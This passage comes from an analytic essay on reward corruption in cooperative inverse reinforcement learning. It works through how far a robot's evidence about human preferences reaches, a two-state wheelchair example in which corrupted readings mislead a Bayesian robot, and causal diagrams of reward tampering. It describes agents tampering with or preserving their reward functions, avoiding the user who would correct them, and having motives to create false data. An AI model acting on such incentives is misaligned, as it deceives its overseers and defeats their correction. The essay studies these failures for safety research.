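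Open space requires a shorter reach than the corridor. On a square grid where the human can move in four directions, 2h² + 2h + 1 squares lie within h steps of an interior square. For q = 10, the robot needs at least 21 observers. Two steps give 13 and three give 25, so three are enough. A square on the edge of the grid needs four steps and a corner needs five, whereas the corridor would need ten in the middle and twenty at the ends.

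These counts favor CIRL, because its robot has to vote over comparisons between places, and an observer can contribute to a comparison only if both places are within reach. Two rooms d steps apart in the middle of the corridor share 2h + 1 − d observers, so h has to be at least q + d/2. With q = 3 and rooms ten steps apart, h has to be at least eight steps instead of three. The robot could link the two rooms by comparing the rooms between them, but the errors in those comparisons would add up.

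A CIRL robot's observers are also close together, so clustered errors, such as those from low sun, can corrupt most of them at once. Stories are less vulnerable because the robot can receive them anywhere in the house.

### How the evidence fades with distance

In reality, evidence does not stop at a fixed number of steps but weakens gradually. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model the CIRL human as Boltzmann-rational, and one of the values they test is β = 5. The following calculation uses that value and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Suppose that the person has two actions whose consequences differ only by one unit of reward, which arrives k steps later. Their Q-values then differ by γᵏ, and she picks the better action with probability

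p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βγᵏ))

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on which action leads to the extra reward. The log odds in favour of the truth rise by βγᵏ each time the human picks the better action and fall by the same amount each time she picks the worse one. If she picks the better action with probability p, the average gain per observation is (2p − 1)βγᵏ. Dividing ln 19, about 2.94, by this gain gives roughly the average number of observations the robot needs to reach odds of 19 to 1.

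| Steps until the reward (k) | Probability of the better action | Observations for odds of 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 2 to 3 |
| 20 | 0.65 | about 16 |
| 30 | 0.55 | about 130 |
| 40 | 0.52 | about 1,080 |

At long distances, the number of choices the robot must watch grows by about 23 percent with each further step, or about tenfold every eleven steps. A majority vote needs a reliable verdict from each observer, so with q = 3 and all seven observers forty steps away, the robot would have to watch more than 7,500 choices.

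Evidence about distant rewards is also easy to corrupt. Suppose the robot mistakes the better action for the worse one 4 percent of the time and never makes the opposite mistake. It still registers the better action 95 percent of the time when the reward is immediate, but slightly less than half of the time when the reward is forty steps away. Watching for longer in the the latter case makes the robot more confident of the wrong answer.

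The numbers depend heavily on the person and on the reward. If she discounts at 0.99 instead of 0.9, she picks the better action 97 percent of the time even when the reward is forty steps away, and about one observation is enough. If the better action brings an extra unit at every step from the fortieth onwards, the difference in Q is ten times as large, and the number of observations needed falls from 1,080 to about 11. But the calculation assumes that a wrong action loses the extra reward for good. In a corridor she can turn round, so a step in the wrong direction only delays the reward by two steps. The difference in Q then shrinks to 0.19γᵏ, and the number of observations needed at twenty steps rises from 16 to about 440. The claim of Everitt and colleagues therefore fits an impatient or careless person and a small, brief reward much better than it fits a patient person making a choice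 with lasting consequences.

### Learning period and planning horizon

The learning horizon, or how far evidence reaches, differs from the learning period, the time during which new evidence can still change what the robot does. Everitt and colleagues note that over a long run, good strategies typically learn about the environment first and then exploit what they have learned. An error left uncorrected by the end of the learning period is likely to remain, however far the evidence could have reached.

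Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this division into a version of CIRL for apprenticeship. The human and the robot take turns in a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase, with no further observations. They prove that the robot's best policy in deployment is to maximise reward for the average θ under its final belief. In their office-supplies example, θ is the value of a paperclip. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. A robot that starts with a uniform belief about θ and sees two staples will act as if θ were 1/6.

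If θ is 1/6 and corruption makes the robot mistake the two staples for two paperclips, it will act as if θ were 5/6 and make 90 paperclips, worth 15 to the human, instead of 90 staples, worth 75. It receives no later observation that could reveal the mistake.

A robot may also end its own learning period when gathering more evidence would lose more expected reward than it would gain. The robot that Fisac and colleagues model can make this comparison because it plans for how its actions will affect its future beliefs. The household robot in the earlier example has seen the person walk to the kitchen once and gives the kitchen hypothesis a probability of 0.88. If heating the right room is worth 1 and heating the wrong one 0, heating the kitchen immediately has an expected reward of 0.88. Watching one more choice would not help, because even a walk to the study would only make the two hypotheses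 equally likely, which gives the robot no reason to prefer the study. Watching two more choices would raise its chance of heating the right room to 0.96. But if each choice takes one step and γ = 0.9, the delay reduces the expected reward to 0.81 × 0.96, or about 0.78, so the robot stops watching and heats the kitchen.

This calculation uses the robot's own belief, so if the first observation was false and the robot's model does not allow for false observations, it stops watching just as early. If it can heat the room and keep watching without any loss, it has no reason to stop, but its choice of action may still lead it away from useful evidence, as when it settles in a corrupt state. Its reason to defer to the person may also disappear once it has nothing more to learn from her.

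Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) involves another horizon, which is how far ahead the algorithm assumes the person plans. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results, especially when demonstrations are scarce. They prove an upper bound on the learned policy's loss that has two parts:

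- The estimation error grows with the assumed discount factor. A higher factor allows more policies to be optimal for some reward function, so an algorithm with few demonstrations can more easily fit the wrong one.
- The planning error comes from looking less far ahead than the expert does. It shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one.

Because the two errors move in opposite directions, an intermediate discount factor can give the lowest total.

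Xu and colleagues tested this with two algorithms on four tasks. Two were gridworlds, one with 100 squares and four goals, the other with 225 squares and six goals. In the other two tasks, the reward depended on nearby objects. The expert's true discount factor was always 0.99. For each task they generated ten environments, tried 20 lower discount factors, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. It was high with very few demonstrations, lower with a moderate number, and higher again with more.

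This finding does not show that a CIRL robot can manage with a short learning horizon, because the demonstrations came from an expert who always acted optimally and the algorithm received them without errors. Changing the assumed discount factor does not give the robot any new place to observe from. It may even waste sound evidence, because a robot that assumes a factor of 0.5 will attribute nearly every choice to nearby rewards. The benefit Xu and colleagues found comes from less overfitting, whereas a longer reach helps under corruption because it provides independent checks.

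### Actions reveal value, not reward

The observer counts treat each observation as information about a state's reward. Strictly, a human action gives information about the state's value, which is its reward plus the rewards that follow. For example, someone who walks into the hall may only want to get to the kitchen.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a learner confuses means with ends. In one example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them better, but look for healthier ice cream if she prefers ice cream and eats vegetables for her health.

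The formal example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a stepping stone with reward −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Yet the stepping stone has a high value because the goal is one step away. Relative to the common state, its value is about 97 and the goal's is about 99. If the learned reward is 95 percent true reward and 5 percent value, staying on the stepping stone appears to earn about 3.9 per step and the full round only about 1.0, so the agent stays.

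Marklund and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed share of value, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The result is consistent with the earlier point that potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, because potential shaping adds only the difference between the potentials of successive states. An agent that stays where it is therefore gains nothing from shaping, whereas this learner receives the value again at every step it stays.

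They also show how the confusion can arise. A common method learns a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and assumes that people add up only the rewards within each stretch. Suppose people also count the value of the state in which the stretch ends. If the data compare single moves from the same state and the comparisons connect all states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then stays on the stepping stone whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is slightly more than 1 when ε is small.

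Marklund and colleagues see signs of the same problem in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and finishing the level would have ended the game. This evidence is suggestive, but the first theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings.

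A CIRL robot with a correct model of the human does not confuse reward with value, because the Boltzmann rule uses Q, which already includes later rewards. But to separate the two, the robot has to know what the person expects to happen after each action. A majority vote does not solve this problem, because if the robot counts every walk into the hall as a vote for the hall, observers in sound rooms will agree on the wrong reward.

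### Teaching, signalling and speech

All these limits assume that the person acts as if no robot were watching. A CIRL human gains when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to choose actions for what they reveal. This is the main reply to the claim that her actions inform the robot about only a few steps.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much teaching helps in a grid navigation task. In the first half of each game, a simulated human moved from the middle of the map while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward of each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features. The human knew the weights, and the robot inferred them with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a noisily optimal human.

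"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares two ways of demonstrating on the same random sample of 500 reward functions. The expert human collected as much reward as she could. The instructive human gave up some reward to bring the features along her path closer to those the robot would expect to see under the true weights. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and better estimates of both the reward and the behaviour it implies. The differences were statistically significant on every measure (F > 962, p < 0.0001). In one example with two areas of high reward, the instructive human visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anything else.

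Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour finds that many reward functions fit the same path.

The instructive human taught the robot about the second area by going there. Going there lets the robot learn about more places, but doesn't necessarily give it more places from which to check each one. If the robot misreads actions near the second area, a visit there gives it more false evidence.

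The robot can learn more from signals, because their meaning need not depend on distance. Malik and colleagues studied this in their cooking game, where a person and a robot receive a reward only if they make the dish the person wants. Suppose she wants either a sandwich, made from one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, made from one portion each of meat and bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by adding meat. If she ignores the robot's uncertainty, she picks at random among the ingredients she still needs, so she may add bread, which both dishes require. In the CIRL solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, so the robot can identify the dish even when she adds no ingredient.

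With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half of the time. Malik and colleagues also tested mismatches between the human's behaviour and the robot's model of her, with three ingredients and four recipes. They averaged success over four robots with different models:

| Simulated human | Teaches as in CIRL | Ignores the robot's uncertainty, as in IRL |
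|---|---|---|
| Rational | 94% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 91% | 41% |

A follow-up tested more kinds of human error, including a bias toward the "wait" action, which is also a signal in this game. Teams in which the human taught the robot were again more successful and coped better with her errors.

The amount of noise in the human's actions still matters. Fisac and colleagues ran a similar game with four recipes and compared an ordinary IRL pair with a pair in which the human teaches and the robot expects to be taught. At β = 5, the teaching pair made the right dish 97 percent of the time and the IRL pair 46 percent. At β = 1, with a very erratic human, the figures were 29 and 24 percent. In another of their examples, the robot began with the false belief that the person wanted a salad. When she waited instead of adding spinach, the robot inferred that she wanted soup.

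There is less evidence from real people. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 participants cooked with a virtual CIRL robot and a virtual IRL robot, knowing which one expected them to teach it. The CIRL robot had only a marginal advantage across all tasks (p = 0.08), but it was clearly better on the hardest tasks, which had five recipes, and ten participants preferred it. Each task lasted only two steps, which Malik and colleagues warn may have made teaching easier. They add that people may not teach as well in longer tasks, where evidence that reaches further would be most useful.

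In all of these experiments the robot registered every action correctly, so they do not test whether teaching overcomes sensory corruption. A robot that expects signals could be more vulnerable to it. If a blind spot hides both the person's hands and the tomatoes she has just added, the robot registers a wait. In the CIRL solution a wait means that she wants a sandwich, but she actually wants soup. A robot that expected no signals would have less reason to draw a firm conclusion from the apparent wait.

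The person also has to notice a mistake before she can correct it. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can calculate the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour. If the robot has misread her, its belief differs from the one she would calculate from her own actions, so she has to spot the error in its behaviour while it is still learning. They also point out that a signal needs a shared convention. If she presses a blue button to ask for the blue object and the robot takes blue to mean red, it will misunderstand her wherever they are.

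Speech would let the human inform the robot about the widest range of places. The definition of a CIRL game allows her actions to include sentences, and a sentence about the study can inform the robot in any room where it can hear her. Both cooking games exclude this by assuming that she cannot or will not name the dish, which Malik and colleagues justify by the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. If she can describe her preferences accurately, she can do so while the robot is in the laboratory or in many different rooms, and a CIRL robot can then meet the same conditions for protection as one that learns from human evaluations. That protection would come from what she says about distant places rather than from the robot watching what she does nearby.

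## A two-state case in which CIRL is misled

Everitt and colleagues use a two-state game to address the disagreement over whether CIRL robots are vulnerable to reward corruption. The robot treats everything it sees as evidence, applies Bayes' rule correctly, and allows for the chance that it misreads the human, but it can still lose all the reward it could have earned.

### The dispute

Some argue that a CIRL robot is safe because it gains nothing by corrupting its evidence. If it blinded its own camera, it would only know less about what the person wants and so serve her worse.

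The opposing view is that a CIRL agent is as vulnerable to corrupted rewards as an ordinary reinforcement learner, because both observe only a signal that depends on the true reward, and that signal can contain errors.

The two arguments are compatible, because the robot in the sunlit study was misled even though it had no incentive to deceive itself. Everitt and colleagues' example tests whether a robot that allows for misreadings can recover from false evidence.

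### The game

The game has two states, s₁ and s₂, and the human prefers one of them. The robot has three actions. Action a₁ always leads to s₁ and a₂ always leads to s₂, whatever the human does. The third action, w, lets the human decide. She has two actions, a₁ᴴ and a₂ᴴ.

A household story makes the numbers easier to follow. Suppose the robot is a powered wheelchair, s₁ is the kitchen and s₂ is the study. The robot can drive the person to either room, or switch off its motor and let her wheel herself. In the study, she can push towards the kitchen (a₁ᴴ) or try to stay where she is (a₂ᴴ). The study floor may slope towards the kitchen, so she sometimes rolls out when she wants to stay. The robot doesn't know how steep the slope is, and the unknown number p stands for this. These are the chances of each outcome when the robot chooses w in the study:

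| Human's action in the study | Ends in the kitchen | Stays in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards the kitchen (a₁ᴴ) | 1 − p | p |
| Tries to stay (a₂ᴴ) | 0.5 − p | 0.5 + p |

Since probabilities can't be negative, p lies between 0 (a steep floor) and 0.5 (a level floor). Whatever p is, pushing towards the kitchen makes her 50 percentage points more likely to end up there. Once she is in the kitchen, her actions have no effect. A step in the doorway keeps her from getting back into the study without the motor, so she stays in the kitchen if the robot chooses w there.

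Whenever the robot chooses w in the study, it registers her as trying to stay. It considers two explanations:

| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room she prefers | Kitchen | Study |
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| What she does in the study | Pushes towards the kitchen | Tries to stay |
| Is the study corrupt? | Yes, the robot misreads her | No |
| What the robot registers | She tries to stay | She tries to stay |
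| Chance that she ends in the kitchen | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Under H1, she wants to leave but succeeds only half of the time. Under H2, she wants to stay and fails half of the time. The robot registers the same action in both cases and then sees her arrive in the kitchen equally often. (One sentence in the report has this move going from s₁ to s₂, but the transition probabilities only make sense if it goes from s₂ to s₁.)

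### Why longer observation does not help

Everitt and colleagues assume that the robot considers corruption less likely than its absence. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 for H2 and 0.1 for H1. It chooses w in the study, registers that she tries to stay, and sees her roll into the kitchen. Its new probability for H2 is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The result is the same if she stays in the study, because that outcome also has a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses. After a hundred observations, the robot has multiplied the weight of each hypothesis by 0.5 a hundred times. These factors cancel, so its belief doesn't change.

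Suppose the room she prefers gives a reward of 1 per step and the other room gives 0. The robot expects 0.9 per step from the study and 0.1 from the kitchen, so it always chooses a₂ and keeps her in the study. If H1 is true, she gets 0 at every step, whereas a robot that knew her preference would get her 1. After 1,000 steps the regret is about 1,000, the largest possible.

Deferring to her would not solve the problem, even though deference is often considered a strength of CIRL. If the robot always chose w, she would reach the kitchen after two steps on average and then be unable to leave, even under H2, where she wants to be in the study. Deferring therefore leads to almost the same result as driving her to the kitchen, and a robot that believes H2 will reject both.

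A more suspicious robot, one that started with a probability of 0.9 for H1, would take her to the kitchen. That is right under H1, but under H2 the robot would be ignoring accurate readings of what she does and keeping her out of the room she wants. The best it can guarantee is a loss of 0.5 per step in either case, which it gets by dividing its time equally between the rooms, as with the mirror-image environments in the No Free Lunch theorem.

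The robot cannot tell which room she prefers because her actions reveal this only in the study, which may be corrupt. If one place can be corrupt, the majority vote would need three places where her actions reveal her preference. Everitt and colleagues therefore find the failure unsurprising given their theorem.

### Adding a place to observe from

One reliable source of evidence can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the house also has a hall, from which the person can wheel herself to either room. She always chooses the room she prefers. The robot knows that its camera works well in the hall, and it reads her choice correctly 95 percent of the time.

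If the robot registers her choosing the kitchen, this observation is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under H1 as under H2. One such observation raises the odds of H1 from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 0.68, which is enough for the robot to prefer the kitchen. A second raises them to 361:9, a probability of about 0.98. If H1 is true, the robot has a 90 percent chance of reading both choices correctly. If it reads one correctly and the other wrongly, the two observations cancel and it has to watch again.

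The robot recovers this quickly only because it knows the hall is sound. Suppose instead that the hall and the study each have an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, that a corrupt room always gives the wrong answer, and that the robot has watched long enough to rule out chance errors. The two rooms disagree, so either the study is corrupt and the hall sound, or the reverse. Each case has a prior probability of 0.1 × 0.9, which leaves the robot with even odds. If a landing with the same independent chance of corruption then gives the same answer as the hall, the probability of H1 rises to 0.9.

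### A cluster of corrupt states

Everitt, the 2017 report's lead author, had published an earlier version of the example in a forum post on CIRL and "wireheading", which usually means an agent taking control of its own reward signal. In the post, he considers a robot that trusts an estimate of a state's reward only when it has several sources for it. That may help somewhat, but a similar example still works if s₂ is replaced by a cluster of states that all agree with one another.

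Suppose five rooms face the low sun instead of one. In each, the robot registers the person as trying to stay in that part of the house, although she wants to go to the kitchen. A rule that requires matching observations from three or even five rooms would accept the false conclusion.

A Bayesian robot can do even worse if it misjudges how the errors are related. If it gives each room an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, H1 requires five separate faults, and the odds in favour of H2 are 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. Two sound readings from the hall then raise the probability of H1 to only 0.6 percent. But if the robot knows that the same sun shines into all five rooms, so either all are corrupt or none are, the odds stay at 9 to 1. The two readings then raise the probability of H1 to 98 percent, as they did with a single study.

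A larger cluster is therefore more convincing only to a robot that treats its rooms as independent evidence. Even that robot would recover if it kept observing from the hall, since five readings in favour of the kitchen would bring its probability for H1 back to about 0.98. The cluster does lasting harm when the robot stops observing too soon or has no uncorrupted place outside the cluster from which to learn about the rooms inside. The cluster doesn't contradict the majority-vote theorem, because its five corrupt rooms count as five towards q, and the vote would need at least eleven observers.

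### Known and unknown transition probabilities

In the forum version, the robot knows the transition probabilities. The supervisor prefers s₁ and tries to get there from s₂, but the robot registers the other action. The robot assumes that states are not corrupt unless it has evidence that they are. After a learning phase in which it chooses w, it settles in s₂.

Knowing the transition probabilities can provide this contrary evidence, because the robot can compare the action it registered with what happened next. With the later report's numbers, a robot that knows the floor is level (p = 0.5) also knows that a person who tries to stay in the study never ends up in the kitchen, while a person who pushes towards the kitchen gets there half the time. The first time she arrives in the kitchen after the robot registered an attempt to stay, it can conclude that it misread her, provided that it considers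 misreadings possible. The original CIRL robot does not consider them possible, so it could not explain her arrival.

On a floor known to be steep (p = 0), the clue is weaker. A person pushing towards the kitchen always reaches it, while one trying to stay rolls there half the time. Each arrival doubles the odds that the robot is misreading her, so eight in a row raise the probability of H1 from 0.10 to about 0.97.

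Everitt and colleagues close this gap by making p unknown. The robot can then attribute her arrivals in the kitchen either to her pushing or to the slope. With their numbers, however, both explanations fit only if she arrives exactly 50 percent of the time. If the robot correctly reads her as trying to stay, it should expect her to arrive between 0 and 50 percent of the time, depending on p, and if it misreads her, between 50 and 100 percent.

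Suppose she wants the kitchen and p is really 0.4. She then gets there 60 percent of the time, and no slope can make this rate consistent with a correct reading. A robot that considered every value of p could discover the error, but it would need about 250 observations on average to raise the probability of H1 from 0.10 to 0.95, because it would have to distinguish a rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent.

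The match is less of a coincidence if her actions have less influence. If pushing towards the kitchen made her only 20 percentage points more likely to get there, any rate between 20 and 80 percent would fit both explanations. A robot that has to judge a person by actions with weak or unreliable effects would therefore find the two explanations harder to tell apart than in the example.

### Objections to the forum version

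One commenter on the post objected that the robot could do things the supervisor could not. The supervisor cannot move from s₁ to s₂, so her actions in s₁ give no information about which state is better, but the robot can make that move at any time. If it couldn't, its belief about s₂ wouldn't matter. The commenter asked what would happen if the robot and the supervisor had the same actions.

Everitt replied that the robot only has to be able to force a stay in s₂. It doesn't need to be able to move there from s₁, because that move could happen at random. The example depends on the human's action in s₁ revealing nothing about s₂.

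The wheelchair example shows why the robot's power to stay matters so much. Suppose its motor cannot climb the step, but a carer lifts the chair back into the study with probability 0.1 at each time step. If H1 is true and the robot always lets the person wheel herself, she leaves the study on half of the time steps she starts there and spends five sixths of her time in the kitchen. If the robot can lock its wheels, it does so the first time the carer brings her back, and she never returns to the kitchen. The objection therefore holds for robots that cannot override the person at all, but it is weaker for robots that can, and a useful assistant will often need to do things that the person cannot do herself.

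Another commenter disliked that the example relies on a false observation. An automated system that acts in the human's place in s₂ would produce the same result, and a programmer could easily make this mistake. The robot does not fundamentally distinguish between a person and an imperfect machine standing in for her. The commenter also suggested an example in which the human does not act on her own preferences. CIRL requires that she act on them and that the robot observe her correctly, and the commenter thought that dropping the first requirement gave a better example of wireheading.

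Everitt agreed that a person who acts irrationally in some state, for example because of drugs or propaganda, could be modelled in much the same way. He chose a sensory error because it doesn't require an irrational human, and because he wanted to show the robot wireheading itself rather than the human being wireheaded. To show that such errors are plausible, he pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network misclassify them.

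The commenter's versions are simpler in that they don't need a carefully chosen unknown slope. If an automated system holds the chair in the study, or the person is drugged and stays there against her own interests, the action that the robot registers really takes place. The transitions then fit that action perfectly, so the robot cannot discover the error from them even if it knows p.

The versions also differ in whether another vantage point would help. If a drug affects the person only while she is in the study, her choices in the hall are still sound, and two of them could correct the robot as before. Propaganda about the study would still affect her in the hall, so her choices there would only confirm the robot's error. Adversarial examples only partly support the sensory version, because they show that a recognition system can be confidently wrong, but the two-state example also needs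 an error that recurs in one place and is always in the same direction.

### What the example establishes

The example shows that corrupt rewards can mislead a robot even if it uses its observations only as evidence. The robot considers the correct explanation, but it fails because nothing it can observe distinguishes that explanation from the false one. Everitt and colleagues add that their results are not relevant when the exact relation between the observed and the true reward is known, because a non-corrupt reward can then be defined. For example, if the robot knew that the study reverses her two actions, it could correct for the reversal.

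The example also doesn't show that CIRL is as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learning. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues say that misleading a CIRL robot takes a substantially more involved construction than misleading a reinforcement learner, and that CIRL may therefore be less vulnerable. One sensor that reads too high is enough to mislead the reinforcement learner in the shower. For the CIRL robot to be misled, it has to misread the person systematically in one state, have no sound evidence from any other, be unable to detect the error from what happens next, and be able to keep her where she doesn't want to be.

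The misreading must also closely resemble an accurate reading. Suppose that, in a sound study, the robot would register a person who wants to stay as pushing towards the kitchen 5 percent of the time. If she wants to leave and the sun hides this 80 percent of the time, the robot registers a push towards the kitchen the other 20 percent. A robot that knows both rates needs about 37 observations on average to raise the probability of H1 from 0.10 to 0.95.

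Needing more conditions doesn't necessarily make the failure rare, though, because some of them may often occur together. If the person seldom visits a place or cannot easily leave it, her actions elsewhere also reveal little about it. Everitt and colleagues don't estimate how common such places are, and a constructed case cannot show this.

They conclude that highly intelligent CIRL agents may be prone to wireheading, because they may find states where all the evidence points to a very high reward. In the forum post, "wireheading" covers any agent in a state where the observed reward differs from the true one, so the robot in the sunlit study qualifies even though it never tried to deceive itself. A more capable robot could end up in such a state more often because it searches more widely. If one state in a hundred falsely looks perfect, a robot that examines ten states has about a 10 percent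 chance of finding one, while a robot that examines three hundred has about a 95 percent chance. A robot that found such a state would prefer it to states whose observed rewards are accurate but lower.

The example also depends on the human not using her actions as signals. In the kitchen, neither of her actions has any effect, but the robot sees both correctly. A CIRL human has a reason to signal what she wants, and here she could do so without losing any reward. She might push towards the study door if she prefers the study and away from it if she prefers the kitchen. If the robot knew this convention and read her correctly 95 percent of the time, two pushes away from the door would raise the probability of H1 from 0.10 to about 0.98, just as two choices in the hall did. The best pair of policies would do at least as well on average as this convention, so the robot would lose very little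 over a long run.

Everitt and colleagues instead treat her actions in s₁ as uninformative, which fits a person who acts as if no robot were watching. Their shorter conference paper presents the same case as a problem for inverse reinforcement learning in general. In CIRL, the robot can be misled this way when the person doesn't teach or the robot doesn't know her signals. A real person in the kitchen may well sit still, because pushing the wheels gets her nowhere and she has no reason to suspect that the robot has misread her until it drives her back to the study.

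## Causal models of whether the robot gains by corrupting its evidence

In the two-state example, false evidence misleads a robot that did nothing to produce it. A robot might also have a motive to produce false evidence, for instance by persuading the person to ask for whatever is easiest to provide. These two failures need different remedies. More vantage points can expose a false observation, but a robot that gains from false observations may corrupt those vantage points too. Removing the motive does not help a robot whose camera is blinded by the sun. Researchers study motives with causal models, which represent what the robot's actions can affect and what its reward depends on.

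### Reading motives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the agent's decisions as squares, the rewards it maximises as diamonds, and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

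A diagram for the household robot could have five nodes:

- Θ, a circle: the room the person prefers
- A₁, a square: whether the robot draws the study blind
- D, a circle: what the robot then registers her doing
- A₂, a square: which room the robot heats
- R, a diamond: the reward

Solid arrows run from Θ and A₁ to D, and from Θ and A₂ to R. A dotted arrow runs from D to A₂.

The robot can have a motive to influence a node only if the node lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. D lies on such a path, A₁ → D → A₂ → R. But if every path from a node to the reward passes through one of the robot's decisions, its only motive for influencing that node is to make it more informative. The only path from D to R passes through A₂, so the robot may want better evidence about her but gains nothing from false evidence.

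This changes if the reward depends on the record, which adds an arrow from D to R. Suppose that with the blind drawn, the robot reads her correctly 95 percent of the time, and with the blind open, it always registers her as staying in the study. The robot knows this and starts with even odds. Heating the right room is worth 1, and heating the kitchen subtracts 0.2 from the reward.

| What the reward depends on | Expected reward, blind drawn | Expected reward, blind open |
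|---|---|---|
| Her preference | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| The robot's record | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A robot that aims to satisfy her preference draws the blind, but one that aims to satisfy its own record leaves it open, because the record always favours the cheaper room when the blind is open.

A diagram can rule out a motive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. If the kitchen cost nothing extra to heat, the second robot would have the same diagram but no preference. The analysis also covers only motives, not whether the evidence is accurate. If the first robot wrongly believed that its camera worked equally well with the blind open, it would have no reason to draw the blind, and the sun would still mislead it.

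### Data corruption and decoupled data

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses causal graphs to study agents with a reward predictor, a component that learns from human data how much reward to give. The reward-tampering paper, which first appeared in 2019, supersedes this report, but the report's account of decoupled data is directly relevant to CIRL.

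They use "data corruption" to mean corruption of the data, of the human who provides them, or of what she observes. An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt data if it prefers to do so because the false data will make the predictor give higher rewards, and an indirect incentive if it prefers a corrupting policy for any other reason. For example, a robot has a direct incentive if it tricks the person into asking for the study because the study is easy to heat. If it stays in the sunlit study because it thinks she wants it there, and so keeps collecting false readings, its incentive is indirect.

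Everitt and Hutter consider indirect incentives dangerous mainly when the false data reinforce the behaviour that produced them, and cite the 2017 paper's CIRL example as such a case. Decoupled data can break this loop by letting the robot judge some places before visiting them. Comparisons between past events let a predictor withhold high reward from a situation that looks good until data from trusted situations confirm it.

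If the predictor gives low reward to every policy that corrupts data, the agent has no reason to start, but a direct incentive may still outweigh that low reward over a long period. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, while a campaign of false data earns nothing for ten steps and then, once the predictor has learned from it, 1 per step. The campaign's total reward equals that of honest work after 50 steps and exceeds it from then on. A predictor that learned more slowly would take longer to mislead, but it would also take longer to learn from the human's corrections. A more short-sighted agent would have less incentive to corrupt data, but it would be worse at long-term planning. Everitt and Hutter conclude that decoupled data may not be enough protection on its own, and that the direct incentive looks especially hard to deal with.

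A reader of a draft of their report raised a different objection. People can tell a robot a lot about ordinary situations, and stories can cover some unusual ones, but the robot may still be wrong about new situations that nobody has mentioned. Even if all its data are true, it may misinterpret them. The majority-vote theorem doesn't solve this problem, because a situation that nobody has described or demonstrated has no observers. The robot has to generalise to it from familiar cases, and comparing reports about the kitchen won't show whether it generalises correctly.

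### Which designs remove the motive

The 2021 paper compares several designs in a small gridworld. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but its user wants only diamonds. At the start, the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can change the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1 by standing on certain tiles, and visiting the user sets both values correctly.

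| Design | Optimal behaviour in the gridworld | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds | To change its reward function |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | To preserve its reward function |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds | None |
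| Learns the intended reward directly, as in CIRL | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds | To get more informative data |
| Uses the reward function the user would have set under a fixed safe policy | Predicts that function and collects diamonds | To learn more about that function |

An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing from inflating a later one. But if it foresees that a new function will change its own later behaviour, it has reason to keep its current one. It loses this reason if it plans as though it would go on pursuing its current function, but then it also fails to anticipate corrections. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but it starts to steal because its reward predictor has not yet learned this.

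CIRL avoids this problem because the robot pursues the intended reward from the beginning. Everitt and colleagues show that such a robot can have no motive to influence the human's data except to make them more informative, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The data do not affect the state of the world.
- The user's preferences do not directly affect how the world changes.
- The reward does not depend on the data.

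A CIRL game doesn't strictly meet these assumptions if the data are the human's actions, because her actions change the world and the reward function may depend on them. The robot might, for example, want her to carry in the shopping so that it gets indoors. The result applies better to the robot's record of her actions, such as a camera image that nobody else uses. The robot may want to influence her actions for their effects, but it still gains nothing from a false record of them.

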